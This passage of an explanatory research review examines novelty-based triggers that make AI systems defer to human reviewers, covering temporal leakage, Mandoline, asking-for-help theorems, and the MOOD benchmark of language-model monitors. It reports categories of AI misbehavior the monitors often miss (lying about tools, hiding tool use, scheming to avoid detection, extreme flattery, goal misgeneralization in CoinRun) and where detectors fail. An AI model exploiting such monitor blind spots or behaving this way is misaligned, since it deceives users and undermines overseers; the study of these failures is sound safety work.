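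The insurer can delete the dates from a claimant's letter, but it can't remove everything else that changes over time as it could by dropping columns from a table. Vocabulary, topics and style all drift, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes. *SoK* (2024) tried a word-counting classifier, like the one Das and colleagues built, on several collections of older and newer text. On Wikipedia event pages, the classifier relied mostly on the years mentioned in the text. On abstracts of scientific papers, which rarely contain dates, its AUC was only 0.60, and the useful words included "training" and "github".

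One of the collections in *SoK* in effect tests the insurer's repair. It contained two groups of old books that volunteers had put online at different times, matched by original publication year between 1850 and 1910. The classifier still separated the groups almost perfectly, because the standard text at the start and end of each file had changed. After *SoK* cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89. The files put online earlier had more old-fashioned formatting and more offensive words. In another collection, the texts could be told apart by whether they used "didn't" or "did not".

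Some of this separation comes from factors other than time. *Leak It* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.646 for a word-counting classifier on two groups of text with no time gap between them, so the 0.60 for abstracts is weak evidence of a difference due to time. The results for the old books are much stronger evidence. References can also indicate when a text was written. Das and colleagues classified a scientific paper as written before March 2023 if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule identified 10.6% of the older papers with no false positives.

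Language models can date text even when the dates have been removed, using subtler clues. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) masked the names, numbers, places and dates in transcripts of companies' earnings calls and asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, where they came from. For Apple's calls, it gave the right quarter and year 93.2% of the time. It also dated a call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen to the first quarter of 2018, based on a passage mentioning production bottlenecks and a change in the tax laws.

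Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, gave a newer model undated summaries of the American economy for 147 different months. It named the exact month from prices, policy settings and headlines in 81% of its answers, and came within one month for 99% of the months. The two it missed by more were August and September 2026, the latest in the series, presumably because its training data stop earlier. So this skill depends largely on memory and works better on old cases than on new ones. A novelty trigger only has to separate what came before the cutoff from what came after. Price, Panickssery and colleagues found that probes, simple classifiers applied to a language model's internal activations, separated past from future headlines with about 90% accuracy.

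Removing enough detail from the input can hide the period. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reduced Chinese stock-market data to prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, and replaced company names with codes and dates with day counts. They asked ten leading language models to identify the stock and the date. No model got both right more than 1.5% of the time, even with five guesses at the stock and seven trading days' leeway either way on the date. The insurer could treat its numerical columns similarly, replacing the filing date with the number of days since the damage and the repair price with its ratio to the month's average, because those quantities stay comparable from year to year. Claimants' letters would probably be harder to disguise, since they are much more like earnings calls than tables of prices.

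### Measuring shift only in what matters to the task

The insurer could choose which differences between old and new count, instead of hiding them all. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this. The method was designed to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without knowing the right answers, but a trigger could use its density ratio.

The method depends on sorting a case's properties by whether they have changed since training and, if so, whether they matter to the task. The user knows about some of the properties that have changed and matter, but has missed others. The insurer hopes the date is a property that has changed but doesn't matter.

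Chen and colleagues give an example in which an irrelevant number always lies between 0 and 1 in the old data and between −1 and 0 in the new. The density ratio is then 0 for every old case. If the user weights old cases by that ratio to estimate the model's accuracy on new ones, the estimate is zero, however good the model is. Leaving the irrelevant number out of the ratio solves the problem.

Mandoline leaves it out as follows:

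1. The user writes "slices", which are short functions that answer yes or no about a case. One might check whether a sentence contains the word "not", or whether a claim includes an injury.
2. The program runs the slices on labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones, so that each case becomes a row of yes-or-no answers, g(x).
3. It estimates the density ratio over these rows instead of over the full inputs.
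4. It weights each old case by its ratio and averages the model's results.

For the error rate, the last two steps amount to

R_deploy = E_train[ ( p_deploy(g(x)) / p_train(g(x)) ) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} ]

Suppose the insurer writes only the injury slice. Injury claims made up 10% of the old data and make up 30% of the new. The model gets 13% of injury claims and 3% of other claims wrong, which gives the 4% error rate on old data. To match the new mix, the estimate weights each old injury claim by 3 and every other old claim by 7/9. The estimated error rate on new claims is then 0.3 × 13% + 0.7 × 3% = 6%. The date doesn't affect this estimate because no slice uses it.

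The table compares Mandoline's estimates with two alternatives. It gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and the true accuracy on new data.

| Task and change | Old accuracy, uncorrected | Ratio over all features | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying faces; blurry photos rise from 1% to 30% | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Detecting toxic comments; the groups they mention change | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
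| Judging whether one sentence follows from another; new genres | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

Mandoline did best on the faces and the sentences, while the ordinary ratio did slightly better on the comments. The slices don't have to be perfect, since simple keyword searches on the comments (such as "man" or "men" for mentions of men) worked about as well as labels. However, none of these shifts came from the passage of time, and for the faces and comments the researchers knew which slices to write because they had created the shift themselves.

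In a harder test, the accuracy of the estimate depended heavily on the choice of slices. The new data were pairs of sentences designed to share most of their words, which is rare in ordinary data. With one slice, for shared words, the estimate was off by 16.9 points. Slices for negation, sentence structure and the model's own uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9. Using the output of a classifier that separates old data from new as a slice reduced it to 0.6, but that worked because the researchers had mixed 1% of the new pairs into the old data. The insurer's old data has no claims from the future, so the same slice would contain every new claim and no old ones, and the ratio would be infinite again.

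Mandoline therefore requires its user to know in advance what will change. Any change that matters but isn't covered by a slice biases the estimate, and users won't write a slice for battery fires before the first one happens. The old data must also contain examples of what the slices describe, or the ratio is undefined, as before. Finally, the method assumes no concept drift.

A rule that uses the ratio as a trigger gives the same score to all claims with the same answers. With the injury slice alone, 300 of the day's claims tie at a ratio of 3, but the reviewers have time for only 50. More slices break the ties but leave fewer old claims for each combination of answers. If the three years brought 1,000 claims a day, spread evenly across the combinations, ten slices would give 1,024 combinations with about 1,070 old claims each, and twenty would give about a million combinations with about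 one each. Mandoline avoids counting every combination by fitting a weight for each slice and for each pair that the user marks as related, but this helps only if the other interactions are unimportant.

### When the date is the only sign of a change

Masking loses useful information even when it succeeds. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model read earnings calls and estimate the risk that the company's credit rating would fall within a year. The calls dated from after the model's training cutoff, so it could not have remembered the outcomes. Its estimates predicted downgrades better when it read the original text than when it read masked text. Removing names and numbers, including dates, accounted for much of the loss. An announcement of 10,000 layoffs may be bad news from a struggling retailer and good news from a profitable technology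 company, but the two look the same without the names. Wu and colleagues attribute about 60% of the loss to passages that the model still cited as evidence but judged differently.

The insurer can avoid this loss by masking only the trigger's copy of the letter and letting the model read the original. That doesn't help with a claim whose right answer depends on the date, because a score computed from v alone stays the same when t changes, even if the change reverses the correct decision.

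Medicare, the American public insurer, had such a case in 2025. During the pandemic it had begun to pay for many video consultations with patients at home. Those rules lapsed on 1 October, when Congress had not passed a spending bill. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *medicare telehealth flexibilities have expired* (2025), patients again had to be in certain health care facilities, with limited exceptions. Two claims for a video consultation about a rash might have the same doctor, fee and patient at home, but one is dated 30 September and the other 1 October. Under the rules as they stood that October, only the first was payable.

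A model trained on claims up to September would approve both, with equal confidence unless it had learned to use the date. A trigger without dates would score both as perfectly familiar. It would not detect the change later either. As doctors learned of the change, they would presumably submit fewer claims for home consultations, so the density ratio for those claims would fall below 1 and the trigger would score them as more familiar than before.

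Putting the date back into the trigger would flag every claim from 1 October onwards, including those for broken hips. Medicare's administrators went by the rule that had changed. They first told the contractors who process claims to hold payments. According to CGS Medicare, one of those contractors, the administrators later told them to pay telehealth claims with billing and diagnosis codes for mental health care, along with other claims that clearly met the legal requirements.

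## Can an agent that asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar ever stop asking?

The triggers discussed so far compare each new claim with a fixed reference set, the three years of training data. But the insurer could also add each claim it hands over to that set, along with the reviewer's decision. A kind of scooter claim that was unfamiliar on Monday may then be familiar by Friday, and the reviewers may have less to do. Plaut and several co-authors have proved theorems about when this works, as the mathematical side of the research agenda described earlier.

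Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that makes T decisions in a row. In round t it sees an input x_t and either takes an action y_t or asks a mentor, a person with a fixed policy π^m that assigns an action to every input. When it asks, it learns the mentor's action for that input and takes it. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability that the round passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. A catastrophe here is any harm that nobody can repair, such as a car crash or a serious medical error. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all T rounds unharmed, and the agent's regret is how far its chance falls short of the mentor's:

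R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t)

The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never sees a payoff, because people can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

As the number of rounds, T, grows, the agent's expected regret should approach zero, and so should the share of rounds in which it asks for help. Standard online learning theory, which studies agents that learn while they work, requires only a low average loss per round. That isn't enough here, because an agent with a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fatal error in each round has a low average loss but only about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds.

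### Why asking rarely is unsafe in general

According to the first theorem, if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1, which means that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

Suppose the agent has a million decisions to make and asks 100 questions. The inputs fall into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each section determines which of two actions is right there. The right action is perfectly safe. The wrong one is safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises to 0.005% in the middle. The agent can't use an answer from one section to infer the right action in another, so it has to guess in at least 9,900 of them. It guesses wrong about 495,000 times, at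 an average risk of 0.0025%, so its chance of surviving all million rounds is about 4 in a million, whereas the mentor would certainly survive.

If every round had its own section, the risks would be so small that the agent would have at least a 61% chance of surviving even if it guessed wrong every time. With fewer than 100 sections, its questions could cover them all. Plaut and colleagues therefore choose a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of rounds.

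### Local generalization and the algorithm

The agent fails in this example because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive theorems assume that the policy comes from a known class with limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the Littlestone dimension d, the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the inputs can force the best possible learner to make. Another is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers.

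The theorems also assume what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, state it for any two situations, or states, s and s′:

| μ_t(s, π^m(s)) − μ_t(s, π^m(s′)) | ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

The left side is the difference it makes in state s to take the mentor's action for s′ instead of the mentor's action for s. The right side is a constant L times the distance between the two states. If a reviewer approved a €2,000 hail claim, for example, approving a similar one for €2,050 should be almost as safe as asking again. The agent doesn't have to know L, but it has to be able to measure how far a state is from the nearest one in its memory. Without this assumption, an agent that rarely asks can't reliably avoid catastrophe, even if the policy class has a finite VC dimension.

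In each round, the algorithm works as follows:

1. A default algorithm, designed for settings without catastrophes, proposes an action. It also asks the mentor at random in a small share of rounds, to improve its proposals.
2. The agent looks in its memory for the nearest state in which the mentor chose the proposed action.
3. If that state is farther away than a radius ε, or if there is none, the agent asks, takes the mentor's action and stores the state with the answer.
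4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Familiarity therefore depends on the proposed action as well as the state. Even if a claim is close to dozens of stored claims, the agent asks for help if the mentor refused all of them and the default algorithm proposes to approve this one.

The default algorithm proposes a wrong action in M rounds on average. In each of these rounds the agent either asks, which prevents the mistake, or has a stored answer within ε that supports its proposal, in which case local generalization limits the added risk to Lε. The total added risk is therefore at most LεM. The number of questions is at most a constant times

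k + M + A · E[Dⁿ] / εⁿ

where k is the number of random questions, A the number of possible actions, n the number of features that describe a state, and D the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits. The last term counts questions about unfamiliar states in which the proposal was right all along. For any one action, these states must lie more than ε apart, since otherwise the first answer would have made the second question unnecessary, and only so many such points fit into a space of width D.

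A smaller radius makes mistakes cheaper but questions more frequent. Plaut and colleagues balance the two with ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a class with Littlestone dimension d, this gives

added risk: of order L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · d log T
questions: of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + E[Dⁿ])

If D stays bounded, both the added risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help approach zero. The agent can therefore stop asking almost entirely, though it may take a very long time. Ignoring constants, an agent with one feature asks in about 3% of a million rounds. With ten features, it asks in 53% of them and would need about 4 × 10²⁸ rounds to get down to the insurer's 5%. Plaut and colleagues concede that with many features the bound is "only barely sublinear", and suggest that starting the agent with a set of labelled cases could improve it greatly.

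The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to agents whose actions have lasting effects. In its simplest example, one action leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and only a mentor can tell the agent which is which. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. They prove that the shortfall is at most T + 1 times the bound on added risk, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero.

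### What a clock does to the guarantee

The following argument is an inference from the theorem, not a result from either paper. Suppose that a state consists of the date and one other feature, so n = 2 and ε = T^(−1/3), and that the date moves by 0.01 at every step. Two states separated by j steps are then a distance of at least 0.01j apart, however similar they are otherwise. A stored answer therefore becomes useless once it is more than ε/0.01 steps old.

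| Horizon T | Radius ε | Steps for which an answer can last | The agent asks at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 10 | every 11th step |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 4 | every 5th step |
| 100,000 | 0.022 | 2 | every 3rd step |
| more than 1,000,000 | below 0.010 | 0 | every step |

When the agent's inputs include a clock, a longer horizon makes the agent less independent, although it was supposed to make it more so. Once the radius within which a state counts as familiar is smaller than one clock tick, every state is unfamiliar, even if only the date has changed since the previous one.

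This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its bound on questions depends on D. After 1,000 steps the dates alone have spread the states over a distance of about 10, so D²/ε² is about 10,000, and a bound of 10,000 questions allows the agent to ask at every step. For the share of questions to vanish with two features, D must grow more slowly than T^(1/6), or less than tenfold over a million steps, but the clock's contribution to D grows in proportion to T. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues note that their algorithm can handle an unbounded input space and that the number of questions grows with the distance between inputs. That is true with a clock too, but the distance grows so fast that the agent never becomes self-sufficient. The guarantee of self-sufficiency depends on the agent's states staying within a limited region.

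The agent remains safe, because the bound on added risk doesn't contain D and an agent that always asks always does what the mentor would do. But this holds only in the version for classes with a finite Littlestone dimension. The version for a finite VC dimension requires the inputs to be partly random: in each round, any set of states can be at most 1/σ times as probable as it is under some fixed baseline distribution. With a clock, the state in each round always includes that round's date, so the baseline must give each of the T dates a probability of at least σ. Those probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so σ is at most 1/T. Both bounds contain the term 1/σ, which is then at least T, so neither guarantees anything. This matters because even a simple rule like "refuse every claim above a certain amount" has an infinite Littlestone dimension if the amount can be any number, though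 its VC dimension is only 1.

Keeping the radius fixed would stop the trend in the table. With ε = 0.1, the clock alone would force the agent to ask only once every 11 steps. But the agent could never ask less often than that, and the added risk would no longer be guaranteed to approach zero.

### Giving the date less weight

A better repair is to measure time as a fraction of the horizon, so the date runs from 0 to 1 for any T. The states then stay within a limited region, and the bound on questions holds again. In the example, an answer could last 100 steps out of 1,000, or 10,000 out of a million.

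But local generalization also has to hold in the new units. Suppose that following a year-old answer to an otherwise identical claim can add 0.01 to the risk. If the horizon is ten years, a year is a distance of 0.1, so L must be at least 0.1. If it is a hundred years, a year is a distance of 0.01, so L must be at least 1. L grows in proportion to the horizon, much faster than T^(−1/(2n+2)) shrinks, so rescaling solves the problem with the questions but makes the bound on added risk grow without limit.

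Changing the weight given to the date doesn't avoid this. Let each step add λ to the distance and let an answer's risk grow by ρ for each step of its age, so that L must be at least ρ/λ. With two features and a fixed ρ, the bound on the share of questions vanishes only if λ shrinks faster than T^(−5/6), and the bound on added risk vanishes only if λ shrinks more slowly than T^(−1/6). These conditions conflict, so both bounds can vanish only if ρ shrinks as the horizon grows. Giving the date little weight therefore assumes that the right answers hardly change over the agent's whole working life, however long that is, which may be close to true for cracked windscreens.

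Leaving out the date means assuming that the mentor would give the same answer to the same case on any day. The Medicare claims for home video consultations violate this assumption, because no fixed policy for undated claims can approve them in September and refuse them in October. Plaut and colleagues allow payoffs to vary from round to round, but they point out that a fixed mentor policy and local generalization together limit how much the payoffs can vary.

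A more selective measure of distance could handle that case. Plaut and colleagues discuss two X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and one with a 3.1 mm spot. These are normally similar, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good encoding would place them far apart. An encoding of Medicare claims could likewise place consultations before and after 1 October far apart without separating the claims for broken hips. The agent would then ask about a few consultations, store the refusals and stop asking. But whoever builds the encoding would have to know which rule had changed, or the agent would have to learn it from another source.

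### Rejecting only the cases that the old data leave open

Goldwasser and colleagues studied a classifier that can't ask anyone after training, and their guarantee is correspondingly weaker. Their bound on rejections in deployment, which includes the total variation distance, is vacuous for the insurer, as explained earlier. Their main theorem doesn't bound those rejections at all. It says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

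errors on new cases ≤ 2ε* and rejections of cases like the old ones ≤ ε*

where ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n. In this formula, d is the VC dimension of the class of rules and n is the number of labelled old cases, with an equal number of unlabelled new ones. Take the insurer's 1.1 million old claims, a class with d = 10 and a confidence of 95%. The method then lets through errors on at most 6.5% of new claims, whatever the new claims are like, and rejects at most 3.3% of claims drawn from the old distribution. It may reject any share of the new ones.

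The theorem can't guarantee more, because rejecting most new cases is sometimes right. Goldwasser and colleagues give a bound for new cases that resemble old ones. For example, rejected claims with a density ratio of at most 3 make up at most 3 × 3.3%, or about 10%, of all new claims. If claims include their dates, every new claim has an infinite ratio, so the bound applies to none of them.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, nevertheless improves on a novelty trigger, because it doesn't reject a case merely for being far from the old data. It works like their label-free algorithm, except that one of the two rules it compares is always the classifier trained on the old answers. It rejects the new cases on which the two rules disagree. Suppose the insurer knows that repair bills are valid if they lie between two unknown amounts. It has seen valid bills from €200 to €5,000 and invalid ones of €150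 and €6,000. Rules that fit this data can disagree about a new bill of €5,500, but they all classify a bill of €50,000 as invalid. A trigger based on distance would be more likely to flag the €50,000 bill.

If Rejectron's rules may use the date, a clock makes it reject everything, as the label-free algorithm does. Barring the rules from using the date prevents this, but the method then relies on the right answer never changing. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a change in the law as a case their model doesn't cover. Unlike the mentor's agent, Rejectron receives no new answers that could reveal such a change.

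### Novelty without distance

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) measure novelty in a way that limits the effect of a clock. Their agent models the world as a mixture of all computable worlds, with more weight on simple ones. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its model also allows for a large loss, −B. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects more of them. When something unprecedented happens, it can't rule out that permanent losses have begun, so its expected reward falls. Once the expected reward is at or below −1, a mentor takes over.

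In this theory, a moment is novel if a short computer program could read the agent's history from the beginning and stop at exactly that moment. "Stop when someone first opens this valve" is such a program. Formally, the novelty of a moment is the probability that a randomly written program stops there. A program can stop only once, so these probabilities add up to less than 1 over the agent's entire history, and fewer than 1,000 moments can have a novelty of 1/1,000 or more. A ticking clock therefore can't make every moment novel. Step 4,817,203 has a date that no earlier step had, but a program that stops there usually has to contain that number, which makes the program long and therefore improbable.

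The expected number of handovers for safety has a limit that doesn't depend on how long the agent runs:

handovers ≤ B / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step later, and w is the weight it initially gave to the true world. With B = 100, γ = 0.99 and a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 6.9 million. A world whose rules change in complicated ways takes more bits to describe and allows more handovers. The agent also hands over at random in order to learn from its mentors, but less and less often.

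Nobody can run this agent, because no computer can calculate its model of the world. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows that, for decisions over a limited number of steps, an approximation would make the same handover decision as the exact agent as long as the gap between the expected reward and the threshold is larger than the approximation's error. Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that their agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. For instance, if the mentors never perform better than a human, the agent may never do so either, because superhuman performance would be new.

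## What happens when most of what is new is harmless?

The novelty detectors that engineers build can't distinguish good novelty from bad either. How much this matters depends on how often they flag each kind. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for monitors of language models. A monitor scores each conversation between a user and a model and flags those above a threshold, so the developer can block the reply or pass the conversation to a person.

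### A benchmark with harmful and harmless novelty

The usual monitor is a guard model, a language model trained on labelled conversations to estimate the probability that a new one is unsafe. Commercial guard models are hard to test on unforeseen kinds of failure, because their developers have already trained them on a wide range of known ones and would probably add any newly published kind to the next version. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a narrow set of 85,164 labelled conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests monitors on seven kinds of failure that this set leaves out. The underlying language models' general training data may have described such failures, so the failures are new only relative to the safety training.

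Feng and colleagues then added novelty detectors to the guard model. One of them computes the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal activations for a conversation and its activations for the safe training conversations. The combined score is a weighted sum,

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_novelty(x)

where λ is the largest weight that doesn't make the monitor worse at catching familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. The threshold allows a false alarm rate of 1% on safe conversations like those in the training set, which is about 22 of the 2,160 in the test. To measure harmless novelty, Feng and colleagues had 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili.

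The table shows the share of each test set that the monitor flagged, for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of unsafe conversation | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 2.7% |
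| Hiding the use of a tool from the user | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

Feng and colleagues report that the detector raised average recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, from 38.8% to 44.8%. This average includes the familiar kinds in the first row. For the seven new kinds alone, it rose from 31.3% to 38.1%.

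The detector helped with every kind of failure, but it reacted far more strongly to the translations than to any of the failures. It caught fewer than one in fifty of the conversations with insecure code but flagged 492 of the 500 in Swahili. Raising the threshold enough to stop flagging the translations would probably mean missing most of the extra failures the detector caught.

A plot of a larger guard model's activations suggests why. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and flattering or controlling replies fell close to that line. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training. The detector can then miss a conversation that is new in a way that matters to people.

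Other detectors gave a better trade-off between recall and false alarms. One based on perplexity brought average recall to 43.1% and flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations. It caught only 0.1% of the lies about tools, because averaging dilutes the few surprising words in such a conversation. Another method had a language model estimate how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable. Combined with the guard model, it reached a recall of 41.2% and falsely flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. That recall is 2.4 points above the guard model alone. The Mahalanobis detector added 6 points, but with about 90 times as many false alarms on the translations.

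A small amount of harmless novelty would be enough to fill the day for the insurer's reviewers. Suppose 51 of the 1,000 claims arrive through a new phone app, and the trigger reacts to the app's layout as the Mahalanobis detector did to Swahili. The trigger would send 50 of those claims to the reviewers, leaving no room for the battery-fire claims.

### Twenty Swahili examples and next year's claims

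Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set, and its false alarm rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. They conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms once someone has verified that the novelty is harmless. That seems right for a single change like the new app, because the reviewers could read 20 of the new claims on the first morning and still have 30 places left.

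Swahili is only an analogy for dates, however. MOOD contains no test set of later conversations, so the 98.4% doesn't measure how many of next year's conversations a detector would flag. Translation changes nearly every word, while a year may change only a few. The repair also relied on Swahili conversations already existing and on later ones looking much like the first 20. But the insurer has no claims from next year, and 20 claims from day 1,096 won't show it what claims will look like on day 1,460.

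The insurer can instead repeat the repair by refitting the Mahalanobis trigger every month on the latest three years of claims. The date then adds little more to the distance than it did on day 1,096, when the trigger deferred 17 claims. Refitting doesn't help a density-ratio trigger in this way, because tomorrow's date still lies outside a reference set that ends today.

Refitting also requires someone to decide which new claims are harmless. If the insurer adds all recent claims unchecked, the rule will treat battery fires as familiar, along with claims from the new app. Even a small random sample carries this risk. If 5% of new claims are battery fires, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one, which a reviewer would have to notice and leave out.

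The remaining false alarms also matter more when a change affects every claim. A trigger with a 7.6% false alarm rate hands over about four of the 51 claims from the new app. Once all 1,000 claims come through the app, the same rate produces 76 handovers, more than the reviewers can read.

The insurer might try training on more varied data, so that fewer future inputs are unfamiliar to the model. Feng and colleagues tested a version of this idea by adding some of the held-out failures to the training set. They compared six guard models, each trained on one additional kind of failure, with a single guard model trained on all six kinds, and tested both on a seventh. With the smallest Gemma model, 36% of the scheming conversations were caught by at least one of the six models, while the single model caught 70%. For extreme flattery, the single model did worse, at 43% against 50%. More varied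 training data helped with some new failures, but there was no way to tell beforehand which ones.

### An agent that asks for help too late

A novelty trigger can also fail to fire when the change is dangerous. Trinh, Khanh and colleagues studied such a case in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using the video game CoinRun. The agent runs and jumps through a level and gets a reward of 10 if it reaches a coin, and nothing otherwise. During training the coin is always at the far right. In the test levels it can be anywhere, and the agent often jumps over it and continues to the right-hand wall. It has learned to go to the wall, which in training always led to the coin. This is called goal misgeneralization, where an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in deployment.

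Trinh and colleagues trained a second agent on the changed levels to serve as the mentor. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with various triggers for asking the mentor which action to take. Five triggers used the agent's uncertainty, such as the probability of its most likely action. They set each threshold on training levels, and the agent crossed it almost exactly as often on the changed levels. For example, a threshold that the agent would have crossed at 20% of steps in training led it to ask at about 20% of steps in the test. The overall rate of requests therefore did not show that the coin had moved.

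Asking for help improved the results, even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when it came upon the coin in the wrong place.

The researchers next tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns a compact region around the training data and scores new cases by their distance from its centre. One version used the screen image and the other the agent's internal activations. Both did better than the uncertainty triggers, but neither clearly beat an agent that asked for help at random moments. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so some came before the agent had missed the coin.

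Trinh and colleagues tested whether a better trigger was possible by training two on the changed levels, which a real developer couldn't do. The trigger that used the image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that used the agent's activations asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins lay. The misplaced coin was on the screen, but the agent's activations apparently didn't represent it, so a novelty trigger based on those activations couldn't detect it.

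In later experiments with CoinRun and a second game, Maze, the same group found that a very simple rule did better than elaborate novelty detectors. The mentor now kept control until the end of the level once the agent had asked. In CoinRun, Deep SVDD and a detector based on disagreement between several models did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to call the mentor. The two best methods were a threshold on the agent's highest action probability and a rule that amounts to "ask if you have been stuck for a while". Under that rule, the agent asks with a small fixed probability q at every step, so the chance that it has asked by step k is

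1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.2%, for instance, that chance is 18% after 100 steps and 63% after 500. An agent that reaches the coin quickly seldom asks, while one stuck at the wall will almost certainly ask eventually.

The rule works because the agent loses nothing by going to the wall first. If touching the wall were fatal, help would come too late. The insurer could use a similar rule for claims that stay open unusually long, but that rule wouldn't stop a wrong payment that the model makes in a second.

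### Distance and uncertainty measure something else

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such failures follow from how most detectors work. The detectors they criticise use a classifier trained only to tell familiar classes apart. Some measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither measurement shows whether the input came from a different distribution.

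Li and colleagues illustrated the problem with distance by training an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. The classifier could separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and its features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random training-class image only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

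Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the error a better distance measure could remove. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained a linear classifier directly on features from both old and new images. Even this couldn't fully separate the harder new datasets from the old images, so some of the information needed was probably missing from the features. Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best directions for one new dataset made detection worse on others. An engineer would have to know what would change before choosing the directions, much as Mandoline's user has to know which slices to write.

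The classifier's uncertainty is also a poor sign that an input is new. The classifier can be unsure about a familiar input that is ambiguous and confident about an unfamiliar one that shares enough features with a known class.

This is a sound criticism of these scores as tests for novelty, but a deferral rule has a different purpose. When claims carry a date, every new one comes from a different distribution than the training data, so a perfect novelty detector would send all 1,000 to a reviewer. The insurer wants a reviewer to read ambiguous claims, even familiar ones, so flagging them is an advantage. Confident mistakes on unfamiliar claims remain a danger because Chow's rule does not defer them.

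### What reviewers do with too many cases

If the trigger sends all 1,000 claims to the reviewers, they can either read a random 50 carefully, which catches two of the 40 errors on average, or skim all 1,000. Evidence on how well people skim comes from programmers who approve the actions of AI agents and from doctors who receive automatic warnings.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission to act. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, so they don't approve everything. A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence of carelessness. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced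 the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support making that check the default in its product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

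Suppose the insurer's reviewers skim all 1,000 claims, see the model's proposed decision on each and catch errors at the testers' rates. At 13.6% they would correct about five of the 40 errors, and at 5% they would correct two, no more than if they had carefully read 50 claims chosen at random. If they also wrongly overturned 1% of the 960 correct decisions, they would add about ten errors, more than they corrected, and the insurer would do better to accept all of the model's decisions.

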